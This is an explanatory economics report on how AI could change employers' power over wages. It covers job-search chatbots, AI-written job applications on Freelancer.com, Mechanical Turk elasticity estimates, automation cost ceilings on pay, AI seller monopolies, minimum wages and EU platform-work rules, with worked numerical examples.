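AI could weaken employers' power over wages by making other jobs easier to find and apply for. A chatbot can tell a cashier what other shops pay, write her applications and help her compare offers. In theory, this can raise η a lot for people who know of only one or two employers. The evidence so far is less encouraging. On one large freelancing site, AI made applications easier to write but did not add jobs, and employers found it harder to tell good applicants from bad ones. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, η was about 0.1 even though people could find other work within minutes without a chatbot.

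### How a longer list of jobs raises η

In the framework of Caldwell and colleagues, each worker chooses between not working and a limited list of employers that she knows about and might join. Economists call this list her consideration set.

In the simplest version, each option on the list has an appeal equal to its wage raised to the power α. The number α is high if workers care mostly about pay, and low if they differ a lot in what else they like about a job. A worker's chance of choosing a firm, s, is the firm's appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on her list. If the firm raises its wage by 1%, its appeal rises by α%. The total also rises, but only by s × α%, because the firm is only part of it. Her chance of choosing the firm therefore rises by the difference, which gives a general version of the formula from the example of the support agents:

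η = α × (1 − s)

Each employer added to her list lowers s and raises η. The table assumes that α is 4, that she adds $30 an hour, and that she finds all the jobs, and not working, equally appealing.

| Employers she considers | Chance of choosing this firm | η | Markdown | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 33% | $20.00 |
| 2 | 33% | 2.7 | 27% | $21.82 |
| 4 | 20% | 3.2 | 24% | $22.86 |
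| 10 | 9% | 3.6 | 22% | $23.53 |
| 50 | 2% | 3.9 | 20% | $23.90 |

Adding a second employer to her list raises her wage by $1.82 an hour, while going from ten employers to fifty raises it by 37 cents. No matter how many employers are on the list, η cannot exceed 4 and her wage cannot exceed $24, because the rest of the firm's power comes from differences between jobs.

A firm that pays everyone the same wage faces an average of its workers' elasticities. People who consider few employers count for more in that average because they are more likely to work there. Suppose half the people who might work for a firm consider only that firm, and the other half consider ten employers. The first group then makes up about 85% of the firm's staff, the elasticity the firm faces (η) is 2.25, and the wage is about $20.80.

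Suppose an AI search tool adds ten more employers to the lists of people who already had ten. Those people spread out over more firms, so this firm's remaining staff have fewer alternatives on average. Its η falls slightly to 2.16, and the wage drops to $20.50. If the tool instead adds one employer to the lists of people who had only one, η rises to 2.9 and the wage to about $22.30. AI search tools will therefore do much less to raise pay if most of their users were already considering many employers.

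Search tools could also raise η by ranking jobs by pay. Caldwell and colleagues cite research by Belot and colleagues, who found that job seekers click more on better-paid vacancies. Most models leave out this effect because they assume that workers hear about firms at random, so a firm that raises its wage does not appear on more workers' lists. If a 1% raise put a firm on 0.5% more lists, its η would rise by 0.5. For the worker with ten employers, η would rise from 3.6 to 4.1, above the limit of 4 that applies when pay has no effect on who considers the firm.

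A tool that matches people to jobs well could instead increase employers' power over wages. If it finds a worker the one employer with a ten-minute commute and the shifts she wants, she may be happier there but less willing to leave over pay. In the example, if better matching lowered α from 4 to 3, her wage with ten employers would fall from $23.53 to $21.95.

### What workers think other employers pay

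Knowing that another employer exists does not help much if a worker is wrong about what it pays. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (2024), Jäger, Roth and colleagues used a representative 2019 household survey to ask employed people in Germany how much their pay would change if they had to move to their next-best employer. To test these beliefs, they linked the answers of 558 people to government employment records.

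To estimate what each person would earn elsewhere, the researchers looked at former colleagues who had left the same firm and been unemployed, at least briefly, before starting another job, which suggests they had not left for a better offer. If workers' beliefs were accurate, a person whose former colleagues gained 10% would expect to gain about 10%. The survey respondents expected to gain about 1%, which means they assumed that other employers paid roughly what their own did.

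Errors in measuring coworkers' pay changes could make beliefs look less accurate than they are, but Jäger and colleagues corrected for these errors. They also found nearly the same result when they predicted each person's pay elsewhere from a much larger set of job moves. Former coworkers who lost their jobs may still be a poor guide to what someone could earn by leaving at a time they chose.

Underestimating pay elsewhere mostly hurts workers at low-paying firms. Those at a firm near the bottom quarter of the pay ranking underestimated what they could earn elsewhere by about 10 percentage points. Jäger and colleagues show in a model that such beliefs can keep low-wage firms in business even when searching for another job takes no time, effort or money.

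When AI tells some workers what other firms pay, it can raise their coworkers' wages too. Suppose a firm's 100 workers each add $30 an hour to its revenue, and other firms pay $27. If the firm also pays $27, it keeps everyone and makes a profit of $300 an hour. If it pays $24, it keeps only the workers who believe that other firms pay about the same. If there are 60 of them, it makes $360, so it pays $24. Now suppose a chatbot tells 20 of the 60 what other firms pay. Those 20 would leave at $24, and the firm would make only $240, so it raises everyone's pay to $27, including that of the 40 workers who didn't ask the chatbot. But this protection depends on the firm paying everyone the same wage. If it set pay individually, it could give raises to the 20 and keep paying the other 40 $24.

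In an online experiment, Jäger and colleagues also told randomly chosen Germans the average pay of similar workers in the same labour market. This led them to correct their beliefs about their own options. When the information raised a person's estimate of her pay elsewhere by 10 percentage points, her stated chance of quitting rose by 2.6 points. Correcting the error would increase quits among workers at the low-paying firms by about 11%. But people stated these intentions at the end of the survey, and many who say they will look for another job do not. Caldwell and Harmon provide some evidence from what workers actually did. They found that when a worker's former colleagues are at growing firms, her own wages and likelihood of quitting rise, probably because she hears about more jobs.

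### Asking a chatbot about pay

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026), Americans sent ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay in January and February 2026. About 26% were calculations, such as converting an hourly wage to a salary, and 18% were about income from running a business. Another 40%, or about 1.2 million messages a day, were about the pay for a particular role, a role at a particular company, or an occupation. The people who sent these may be comparing jobs, though one person can send several messages and some may only be curious.

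Relative to the number of jobs, people asked about pay most often in creative work, management and health care, and least often in office support, food service and factory production. OpenAI suggests that pay in the latter jobs is already better known or less negotiable, in which case chatbots have less to add there. But cooks and office clerks may also underestimate what other employers pay, as the German workers did, and never think to ask.

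When OpenAI asked its GPT-5.4 model for the national average pay in each occupation from an official source, 99.8% of the answers were within 10% of the government figure. This tested only whether the model could look up a published number. A worker deciding whether to leave her job needs to know what nearby employers pay people with her experience, and OpenAI reported no results on that. A national average could even mislead her. If she earns less than the average in a town where every employer pays badly, she may quit and find nothing better.

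Employers were also disclosing pay more often before chatbots became common. OpenAI cites figures from the job site Indeed, where the share of American job advertisements that stated pay rose from 18% in February 2020 to 58% in September 2024. Chatbots can find and summarise advertised pay, but they can't reveal pay that no employer has published. Job-switching has fallen since 2022 in office jobs exposed to AI, despite whatever workers have learned from chatbots.

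### Cheaper search on both sides

Optimists think a worker's AI agent could check every new vacancy, apply to suitable ones and negotiate, even while she is employed and not looking for a job. Employers' agents could find and approach people who would never have seen the advertisement. If searching became easier for both sides, workers would get more offers. In the earlier Burdett–Mortensen example, doubling the rate of offers would raise average pay from $27 to about $28.40 an hour.

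This gain requires more offers, but when every worker can apply to more jobs, each employer also gets more applicants for the same number of positions. Making jobs easier to advertise can likewise fail to increase hiring. Wiles and Horton found that employers on an online labour market who got AI help with writing job posts advertised more jobs but did not hire more workers. The earlier history of job search is also discouraging, since better-paid offers became rarer for employed Americans even as job advertisements moved online.

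The best evidence on AI-written applications comes from Freelancer.com, a site where people around the world bid for short jobs, such as building a website, by naming a price and writing a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, compared about 33,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and ChatGPT's release with about 28,000 posted from then to July 2024.

The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by about 3%. Each application's chance of success fell by 55%. The average worker in this sample sent only about 23% more applications, so most of the increase came from more people competing for each job. These figures do not isolate the effect of AI, but they show how little workers gain from easier applications if employers have no more work to offer.

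### When every application looks good

AI also changed what employers could learn from an application. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, based on nine questions such as whether the applicant had understood the task. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Writing a tailored proposal took time, and workers who did it were more likely to complete the job successfully. After ChatGPT, employers placed much less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job successfully.

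Galdin and Silbert estimated the consequences by building a model of the market from the earlier data and simulating hiring when proposals gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%. Able workers tended to ask for more money, and they lost jobs to cheaper applicants once they could not show that they were worth it.

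In the simulation, employers' gains from hiring rose by less than 1%, because the people they hired for less were also less able. Most of the 5% drop in pay therefore seems to reflect changes in who got the work and how much it was worth, while employers' share of the value hardly changed. Freelancers on the site also name their own prices, so the wage rule, which assumes that the employer sets the wage, does not directly apply.

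Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effects of an AI tool for writing proposals that the same site introduced in April 2023. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, so the researchers compared changes in their results with changes for workers on cheaper plans. The data covered eight months and more than 5 million proposals. Employers could not see who had used the tool.

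Access to the tool made proposals more tailored, especially for workers whose earlier proposals were generic. It also seemed to raise a worker's chance of a reply from the employer by 5%, but this result did not hold up in further checks. Across the market, the link between a tailored proposal and a reply became 52% weaker. Employers relied more on the site's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, and the link between that score and replies became 22% stronger.

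Cui and colleagues found no change in bids or pay after the tool arrived, which differs from the simulation's result. Many workers could already use ChatGPT or GPT-4, so part of the effect may have come before the tool did. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning bid was about 5% lower after ChatGPT's release, but many other things changed over those years.

Other studies disagree about whether applicants gain from AI help. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which older, non-generative writing software improved job seekers' chances of finding work without making employers less satisfied. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which recruiters care less about. When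 recruiters knew that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on a good letter written by a person.

The effect of AI writing software on hiring may also depend on who benefits most from it. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Empiricrafting's interview with the economist Bo Cowgill, argues that AI can hide differences in skill under some conditions and make them clearer under others. On Freelancer.com, an AI writing tool helped weak writers most, which hides differences. But better writers spent more time editing its drafts, and the same worker was more likely to get an offer for proposals she had edited for longer.

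If employers trust applications less, good workers could become easier to underpay. A freelancer with hundreds of good reviews can take her reputation score to any employer on the site, but most employees have no public score. Their current employer knows most about their work and could hold down their pay, as in the example of the careful drivers whose records only one firm could see. Beginners are worse off because they have no record. AI could also make it cheaper for employers to test applicants directly, by setting and marking work samples or holding long interviews with everyone who applies. This would help good workers get offers, and the results would not depend on who had written the application.

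### Many employers and an η of 0.1

Amazon Mechanical Turk is the clearest case of easy search and easy switching. Businesses and researchers, called requesters, post small tasks such as labelling a photograph, and registered workers can browse them in a central list and start one. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) estimated η on the platform in three ways.

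Dube and colleagues began with records of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. If workers respond strongly to pay, better-paid tasks should fill sooner. A simple comparison did not show this, probably because requesters pay more for long or dull tasks. Dube and colleagues therefore trained software to predict each task's pay and time to completion from its description, size and time limit. Tasks that paid 10% more than predicted filled only about 0.8% faster than predicted, which implies an η of about 0.08.

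They also reanalysed two experiments in which workers finished a short task and were then offered more of the same work at a randomly chosen rate, which measures how well pay keeps workers who have already started. The η was about 0.23 in the experiment where people transcribed text for 10 to 25 cents, and about 0.05 in the one where they tagged images. In the image-tagging experiment, it was only about 0.12 even among people who worked more than ten hours on the site and did it mainly for money.

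Measuring how pay attracts new workers is harder because everyone can normally see every offer. Researchers solved this in three experiments with what Dube and colleagues call a "honeypot". They posted an ordinary task and asked the people who did it whether they wanted to hear about future work. They then randomly divided those who said yes into groups and posted the same new task at a different pay rate for each group, which only that group could see.

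| New task | Pay offered | Share who accepted | Estimated η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort product reviews into positive and negative | 3, 4 or 5 cents | 60%, 59%, 62% | 0.07 |
| Think of uses for a brick | nothing, 5 or 25 cents | 52%, 58%, 69% | 0.12 |
| Compare two pictures | 50 cents or $1.50 | not reported | 0.05 |

Half the people who were offered nothing still thought of uses for a brick. Of the three experiments, only the brick one is precise enough on its own to rule out an η of zero. Together, the three give an η of 0.06, close to the 0.08 from the task records. The average across all five experiments, with more weight on the more precise ones, is 0.14.

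The people in the honeypot experiments had asked to hear about more work, so most of them accepted whatever the pay, and η is lower when s is high. This high acceptance explains only part of the low η. In the review-sorting experiment, about 60% accepted and η was 0.07, so the formula above gives an α of 0.07 divided by 0.4, or about 0.18. Even a requester that almost nobody had chosen would face an η below 0.2.

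### Why easy search did not create competition

Employers' monopsony power comes partly from concentration. Dube and colleagues cite a finding by Kingsley and colleagues that 10% of requesters (employers) posted more than 98% of the tasks. But there were still many requesters for each worker, so Dube and colleagues think differences between tasks matter more.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could find tasks easily but struggled to compare them. The task list showed what a task paid, but not how long it would take, how boring it was, or whether the requester was likely to reject the work and refuse to pay. Workers could not sort tasks by hourly pay, the information they most needed. They tried to get the missing information from forums and from Turkopticon, a site for rating requesters. Amazon could have improved the list, but Dube and colleagues suggest it had little reason to, either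 because it had few competitors or because it needed to attract requesters more than workers.

The low η has two possible explanations, and AI would help with only one of them. Workers may prefer different tasks, in which case a better list of tasks would change little. Or they may find it too much trouble to work out which task is best, in which case software that estimated each task's hourly pay could raise η a lot. Dube and colleagues note that both explanations lead to the same equations, so their estimates cannot distinguish between them. An experiment that gave some workers such software and then varied pay could tell them apart.

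### From small tasks to ordinary jobs

An η of 0.1 is too low for most ordinary jobs. A Mechanical Turk worker can label photographs for one requester and sort reviews for another ten minutes later, so accepting a badly paid task barely limits her other work. An office worker usually has to leave one employer to join another, and the difference in pay is much larger. Few people would spend time comparing tasks to earn two cents more, but a 5% raise on a $40,000 salary is worth $2,000 a year. The experiments also measured decisions made within days, and long-run elasticities are usually higher.

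The difficulty of comparison carries over to jobs, and is probably worse there. A job advertisement gives little idea of what the manager is like, how often people work late or who gets promoted, and a worker may need months in the job to find out. AI could collect some of this information from reviews and former employees. Whether it favours workers may depend on who pays for it. A search assistant that workers pay for has to find them better jobs to keep its customers. An assistant paid by employers has a reason to show their vacancies first, whatever wages they offer, which would weaken the link between a firm's wage and the number of people who consider working there.

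The Uber experiments are a more hopeful comparison, because access to Lyft nearly doubled the η that Uber faced. Driving for Lyft is almost the same job, drivers could compare earnings within a week or two, and they could try it without giving up Uber. AI search tools are most likely to have a similar effect in warehouses, shops and home care, where jobs are alike and pay is easy to compare. But in those short experiments, drivers' η was only about 1 even with access to Lyft.

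## If AI can do most jobs

Better offers help a worker only while other employers still want to hire people. If AI could do whole jobs as well as people can, pay would depend mainly on what the AI cost. This is still hypothetical for most occupations, so nearly all the research on it consists of economic models, most of which assume that employers have no power over wages. In a model that includes that power, a worker's pay could halve without any change in η.

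### A ceiling on pay

Suppose an AI system can do everything a worker does for c dollars an hour, and the firm can buy as much of it as it wants. As with the robots that Azar and colleagues studied, the firm then hires people until the full cost of one more worker equals the cost of the AI:

w(1 + 1/η) = c

which means that it pays

w = η/(1+η) × c

This is the wage rule with the cost of AI in place of the worker's marginal revenue product, and it applies once AI costs no more than she adds. If she adds $30 an hour, η is 2 and AI costs $30, she earns $20. If the cost of AI falls to $15, she earns $10. But the markdown is still one third, as with the $25 machine, because she is now worth only $15 to the firm. The firm's gain from employing her falls from $10 an hour to $5.

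Company accounts could easily overstate the firm's monopsony power. If customers keep paying the old prices for a while, revenue per worker will make it look as if she still adds $30 and the firm keeps two thirds of it. The extra profit comes from cheap AI, and she would earn only $15 even if η were infinite.

The number of people who accept the lower wage depends on how many firms have the AI. If only one firm had it and cut pay to $10, three quarters of its staff would leave. If every employer in the occupation had it, pay would fall at all of them, and about 70% of the workers would stay at half their old pay, based on the market-wide elasticity of 0.5 that Azar, Berry and Marinescu estimated.

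Low pay also slows automation because it reduces the savings from replacing a worker. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) includes this effect in a model and still finds that firms automate too much. Wages can fall close to the cost of the AI, and spending then collapses because the people who still have jobs earn so little.

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, estimates the ceiling from the price of computing. The calculation multiplies the hourly rent of an AI chip by the chip-hours that AI needs for one hour of work, and by the hours of AI work that equal one human hour. Across a range of assumptions, the ceiling is between $1 and $10 an hour for the most capable models at 2024–25 prices, and between 5 and 20 cents an hour for small models that do simple tasks such as sorting documents.

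These figures are illustrative, since Zhu assumes the number of chip-hours instead of measuring it and leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. American office workers earn far more than $10 an hour, and the largest estimated fall in starting pay for exposed jobs is about 11% relative to other jobs. If the ceiling already applied to whole jobs, pay would have fallen much further. More likely, it applies to only some tasks within a job, and people spend more of their time on the rest.

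Zhu concludes that the supply of workers no longer affects pay in work that AI can do, but this follows only because firms in the model have no power over wages. If they had that power, then with a ceiling of $4 and an η of 2, the wage would be $2.67, and anything that made workers more willing to leave would raise it towards $4.

### If workers' alternatives change too

η would probably not stay at 2 after such a large change in the labour market. The table shows what would happen, in three cases, to the worker who earned $20 an hour when AI cost $30.

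| After the cost of AI falls to $15 | η | Wage | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other employers still hire people | 2 | $10.00 | 33% |
| Two of the four local employers stop hiring people | 1 | $7.50 | 50% |
| Many workers would almost rather not work | 5 | $12.50 | 17% |

In the second case, four equal employers hire everyone in the occupation until two of them switch entirely to AI. Each of the others then has half the remaining jobs, so its η drops from 2 to 1. Cheaper AI alone would have cut the wage to $10, and the loss of competition lowers it by another $2.50.

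In the third case, nobody will work for less than $10 an hour, perhaps because savings, family or benefits provide that much, and each extra dollar brings in ten more people. At $20, the firm has 100 workers and an η of 2. When AI costs $15, the most profitable wage is $12.50. Only 25 workers remain, and a small pay cut would drive away a larger share of them than before, so η is 5. Monopsony power has fallen, but workers are worse off. The average rent per employed worker has dropped from $5 an hour to $1.25, and if AI cost less than $10, the firm would employ nobody.

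### Work that AI cannot do

People whose work AI cannot do may gain, because cheaper AI makes the rest of the economy richer. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute at the AI company Anthropic, divides workers into a cognitive group, such as managers and office staff, and everyone else, such as electricians. It calculates how large the gap between the two groups could be by 2030.

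In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI, cognitive workers' pay is 11.5% lower, and other workers' pay is 34% higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. Other workers gain because office work cannot easily replace building or nursing, so demand for building and nursing rises as office work gets cheaper.

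Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They assume that robots do not improve quickly, that an office worker who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, and that markets are competitive. But with one in five cognitive workers looking for a job, employers of the rest would probably gain monopsony power, since each worker could expect fewer offers. Cognitive pay could then fall by more than 11.5%. Electricians could expect more offers, which would reduce their employers' monopsony power and could raise their pay further.

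Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate*, model how AI affects the pay of different workers. In their model, the pay of people whom AI can replace falls to the price of AI. The pay of people such as nurses, who neither compete with AI nor build it, rises in line with output, and the pay of the engineers who build AI rises faster. Retraining replaceable workers as engineers lets more people earn the higher wage, but it does not narrow the pay gap between the two groups. More engineers make AI cheaper to build, and its lower price reduces the pay of the workers who still compete with it.

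### Wages in the long run

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do every task people can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path towards it as a race between automation and investment. The economy needs many kinds of task, and machines take over the simplest first. Wages rise early on because automated tasks become plentiful and human work becomes relatively scarce. But displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and eventually there are too many of them for wages to keep rising.

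In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, total wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. By the time machines can do 91% of tasks, a person earns no more than it costs to use a machine for the same work, even though only people can do the remaining 9%.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages rise indefinitely. If AGI arrives within 20 years, or within five, output grows about ten times as fast but wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks in a short burst but leaves a long list of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover once firms have built enough machines that workers are scarce again. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages keep growing even after AI could do everything.

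*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food, from work that people value but growth doesn't need, such as hospitality and crafts. In the paper's model, as computing power grows, computers do all of the first kind, though people may do it too. Each person earns the value of the computing power that her work saves. That amount stops growing while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Some of the second kind of work may be done only by people, but it pays less than the value of the computing power needed to replace them, since otherwise it would be worth automating.

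Restrepo doubts that a wish for human contact would protect many jobs. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI team as skilled as the world's best therapists were always available. In his model, enough computing power can replace even a person's warmth. Unlike his supplementary jobs, which last only while computing power has more valuable uses, *nostalgic jobs* last if society decides to keep them.

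His most hopeful result is that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If 1% of all workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they did before AGI. The move could not raise total output, because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. So those workers must have been adding at least as much outside the zone, and competition means they were paid for what they added.

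This is consistent with the wage falling from $20 to $10 because prices can fall too. If AI halves the cost of making everything, competition between sellers halves prices, and $10 buys what $20 used to. If AI halves the cost of only one occupation's work, most prices barely change and workers in that occupation are poorer. Restrepo's result is about workers as a whole, so some groups can still lose. He notes that the proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

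The floor may also be lower than it sounds, because it isn't today's wage. In Restrepo's proof, the economy before AGI uses no computing. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse to the level they would have had if machines had never taken over any task.

Employers' power over wages weakens the guarantee further. The argument about the zone concerns what workers add, and employers with this power pay them only part of that. If η fell from 2 to 1, workers' share would fall from 67% to 50%, so pay could drop by a quarter even if workers added as much as before. But an actual zone without AI would limit employers' power by giving workers somewhere else to go, if workers could afford land and tools there.

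Physical work could keep labour's share of income above zero. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that machines struggle with movements people find easy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical work to Restrepo's framework and finds that workers keep a stable share of income if some of that work is impossible to automate. If all of it can be automated, but only with a very large amount of computing power, it is eventually automated as computing power grows.

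### When one company sells the AI

The seller of AI may charge firms much more than the AI costs to run. Suppose AI costs $5 an hour to run and its only seller charges $15. An employer with an η of 2 then pays human workers $10 an hour. If rival sellers pushed the price of AI down to $5, the wage would fall to $3.33. The seller's market power would therefore raise the wages of workers who compete with AI, but also the price of everything AI produces.

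Jackson and Kanik find the same pattern when they compare competing AI producers with a single one. The monopolist sells less AI at a higher price, so pay falls less for workers AI can replace, but total output is lower. The monopolist also has monopsony power over the engineers who build AI, so it hires fewer of them.

They conclude that competition is still better for all workers if the government redistributes the gains, because there is more to share. Without redistribution, replaceable workers do better under the monopolist. At first, taxing the monopolist's profits would not fully compensate them. In a simulation, those profits covered the workers' losses only once AI was about six times as productive as when firms began to adopt it.

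Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025) is more pessimistic about AI monopolies. In their main model, a foreign monopolist sells AI to firms that either automate all their less skilled work or none of it. Displaced workers crowd into the rest of the economy, where their pay falls.

That fall in wages limits what the monopolist can charge, because firms can go back to hiring people. Suppose a product takes one hour of less skilled work, and the wage drops from $20 to $14 as firms automate. If the monopolist charges only for use, its price for doing that work cannot exceed $14. Athey and Scott Morton find that it typically charges as much as this limit allows, so the price of AI depends on what displaced workers can earn elsewhere. Better jobs for them would raise their pay but also let the monopolist charge more.

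Displaced workers' pay falls when AI arrives, and if the AI monopolist later raises its price, goods become more expensive but none of the old jobs come back. In Jackson and Kanik's model, by contrast, replaceable workers gain from a higher AI price because firms still employ some of them alongside AI and can switch gradually between the two. The results differ because the models use different assumptions about how firms automate, which neither pair of economists tests with data.

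Athey and Scott Morton also assume that the monopolist's profits leave the country. This assumption fits a country that imports its AI better than the United States, but they argue that it also approximates an economy where few people share in the profits. A cap on the price per use would not solve the problem, because the monopolist could raise its fixed access fee instead.

Neither model gives ordinary employers power over wages. If employers had this power, an AI seller could charge more. A firm that pays $14 and has an η of 2 saves $21 by replacing one worker, since it can also pay its remaining workers less. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, models the opposite extreme, an economy where one firm is the only employer and the only seller of goods. AI that works without people raises this firm's profit but reduces total production. Barkan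 presents this as an idealised case.

### Fewer, larger employers?

AI could also change how many employers there are. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) predict that AI will first help large firms and later help their smaller rivals. Adopting AI has a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more sales, so large firms adopt first and grow. As AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it and win customers back. In their model, sales concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. They put current American adoption at about 18%, so they expect concentration to fall.

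They compare this prediction with data on listed American companies, measuring adoption by the share of job advertisements that list AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more in industries where the share of such advertisements grew by one standard deviation more. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was 0.1 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

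The change fits the model, but it could have other causes. A small firm can subscribe to an AI service without hiring anyone who has AI skills, so job advertisements may miss much of the recent adoption. The results are also correlational. 18% is so close to 15% that a modest error in the model could mean concentration has not peaked yet.

Concentration of jobs matters more for wages than concentration of sales, and automation can increase sales concentration with little effect on job concentration. In *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Firooz, Liu and Wang (2023) found that in American manufacturing, an increase of one standard deviation in robots per worker raised the top 1% of firms' share of sales by about 10 percentage points. Their share of employment hardly changed, because these firms expanded mostly by adding robots.

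AI that replaces workers could have a similar effect, and a firm could even lose power over wages as its sales grow. Suppose a firm has a quarter of the local jobs and an η of 2. If it replaces half its staff with AI and other employers keep theirs, its share of the remaining jobs drops to 14% and its η rises to 3.5. But if it keeps its staff and uses AI to take so many customers from local rivals that they cut half their jobs, its share rises to 40% and its η drops to 1.25. Researchers could not tell these outcomes apart using national sales figures. They would need to know how many people each local employer employs.

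## Laws and union contracts that limit employers

If AI can do a worker's job for $15 an hour and η is 2, her employer pays her $10. A minimum wage or a union could raise her pay to as much as $15. Neither could restore the $20 she earned when AI cost $30, because the firm would buy the AI instead. Most new rules on AI at work cover monitoring and dismissal, and few cover pay.

### Worker power or technology

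The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a Washington think tank with close ties to unions, argues that blaming AI for inequality and unemployment diverts attention from their root cause, excessive employer power. Its economists Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer say technology mostly affects how fast the economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who benefits. They would respond to AI with better social insurance, fewer barriers to forming unions, and lower unemployment.

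All of these measures could help the worker whose employer can buy a $27 machine. She earned $22.50 when her alternative was worth $18. If better benefits or more job offers raised that to $20, she would get $23.50. If a union instead raised her share of the gain from half to three quarters, she would get $24.75.

The evidence from German factories partly supports the institute. In both eastern and western Germany, the estimated effect of robots on routine workers' markdowns was more than five times as large where union coverage was low, though only the eastern estimate is distinguishable from zero with corrected standard errors. Robots were not the main source of German employers' power, which was greatest over nonroutine manual workers. *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law* (Naidu and Posner, 2021) cites a finding by Benmelech and colleagues that competition from Chinese imports increased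 employer concentration and lowered wages in the United States, particularly where workers were not in unions.

But in Byambasuren's estimates, the average German markdown fell while union coverage fell. If weak unions were the main cause of employer power, the markdown should have risen, as it did in Mertens's estimates. In Arnoud's American data, the threat of automation also lowered pay more where unions were stronger.

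The institute's argument is weaker for AI that lowers the value of the work itself. The worker in the opening example was better off at $20 with a powerful employer and expensive AI than she would be at $15 with cheap AI and an employer that had no power over wages. Bivens and Zipperer think AI is unlikely to devalue labour on a large scale, but if it did, they would redistribute ownership of the businesses that gained from it.

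### How high a minimum wage can go

A minimum wage removes a powerful employer's reason to hold back on hiring, since the firm has to pay everyone the minimum anyway. If a worker adds $30 an hour and earns $20, any minimum between $20 and $30 raises her pay without reducing employment, and can increase it. If every employer in the occupation had to pay $25 instead of $20, about 12% more people would take these jobs, assuming a market-wide labor supply elasticity of 0.5. If the minimum were above $30, the firm would lose money on each worker.

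AI that can do the whole job lowers the top of this range to the AI's cost, c. Without a minimum wage, the firm pays η/(1+η) × c, so the safe range is c/(1+η) wide. With η at 2, the range runs from $20 to $30 when AI costs $30, and from $10 to $15 when AI costs $15.

A minimum wage that once had no effect could eliminate jobs as AI becomes less expensive. An $18 minimum doesn't affect a worker who earns $20 an hour. But if AI could later do her work for $15 an hour, the firm would replace her because it could not legally cut her pay below $18. Zhu's illustrative wage ceiling of $1 to $10 an hour for the most capable models is already below the minimum wage in many American states, although it leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work.

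A minimum wage below the cost of the machine can prevent automation because, as Azar and colleagues point out, it stops the employer from cutting its remaining workers' pay. The table shows this for the firm with 100 jobs, an η of 2 and a machine that costs $25 an hour, assuming that other firms' pay does not change.

| Minimum wage | Hourly pay | Workers | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16.70 | 69 | 31 |
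| $18 | $18.00 | 81 | 19 |
| $20 | $20.00 | 100 | 0 |
| $24 | $24.00 | 100 | 0 |
| $26 | – | 0 | 100 |

The finding that higher minimum wages raised American robot adoption suggests that many factories were closer to the last row than to the middle rows. Higher minimum wages could still reduce robot adoption where employers are powerful. A better test would check whether minimum wages raise robot adoption less in places with few employers.

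### Platform workers in the European Union

Minimum wages usually cover only employees, and many delivery and ride-hailing apps treat their workers as self-employed. A survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux found that they earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the French minimum wage. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), an article by two Human Rights Watch staff, cites this survey and an official estimate that one in five platform workers in the EU has the wrong employment status.

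*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees can claim the minimum wage where one exists. The presumption does not automatically apply in tax or social security cases.

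The directive could also raise η by letting workers take their data, including ratings and reviews, to another company free of charge. Careful drivers could then get better offers, if rival platforms choose to use the data.

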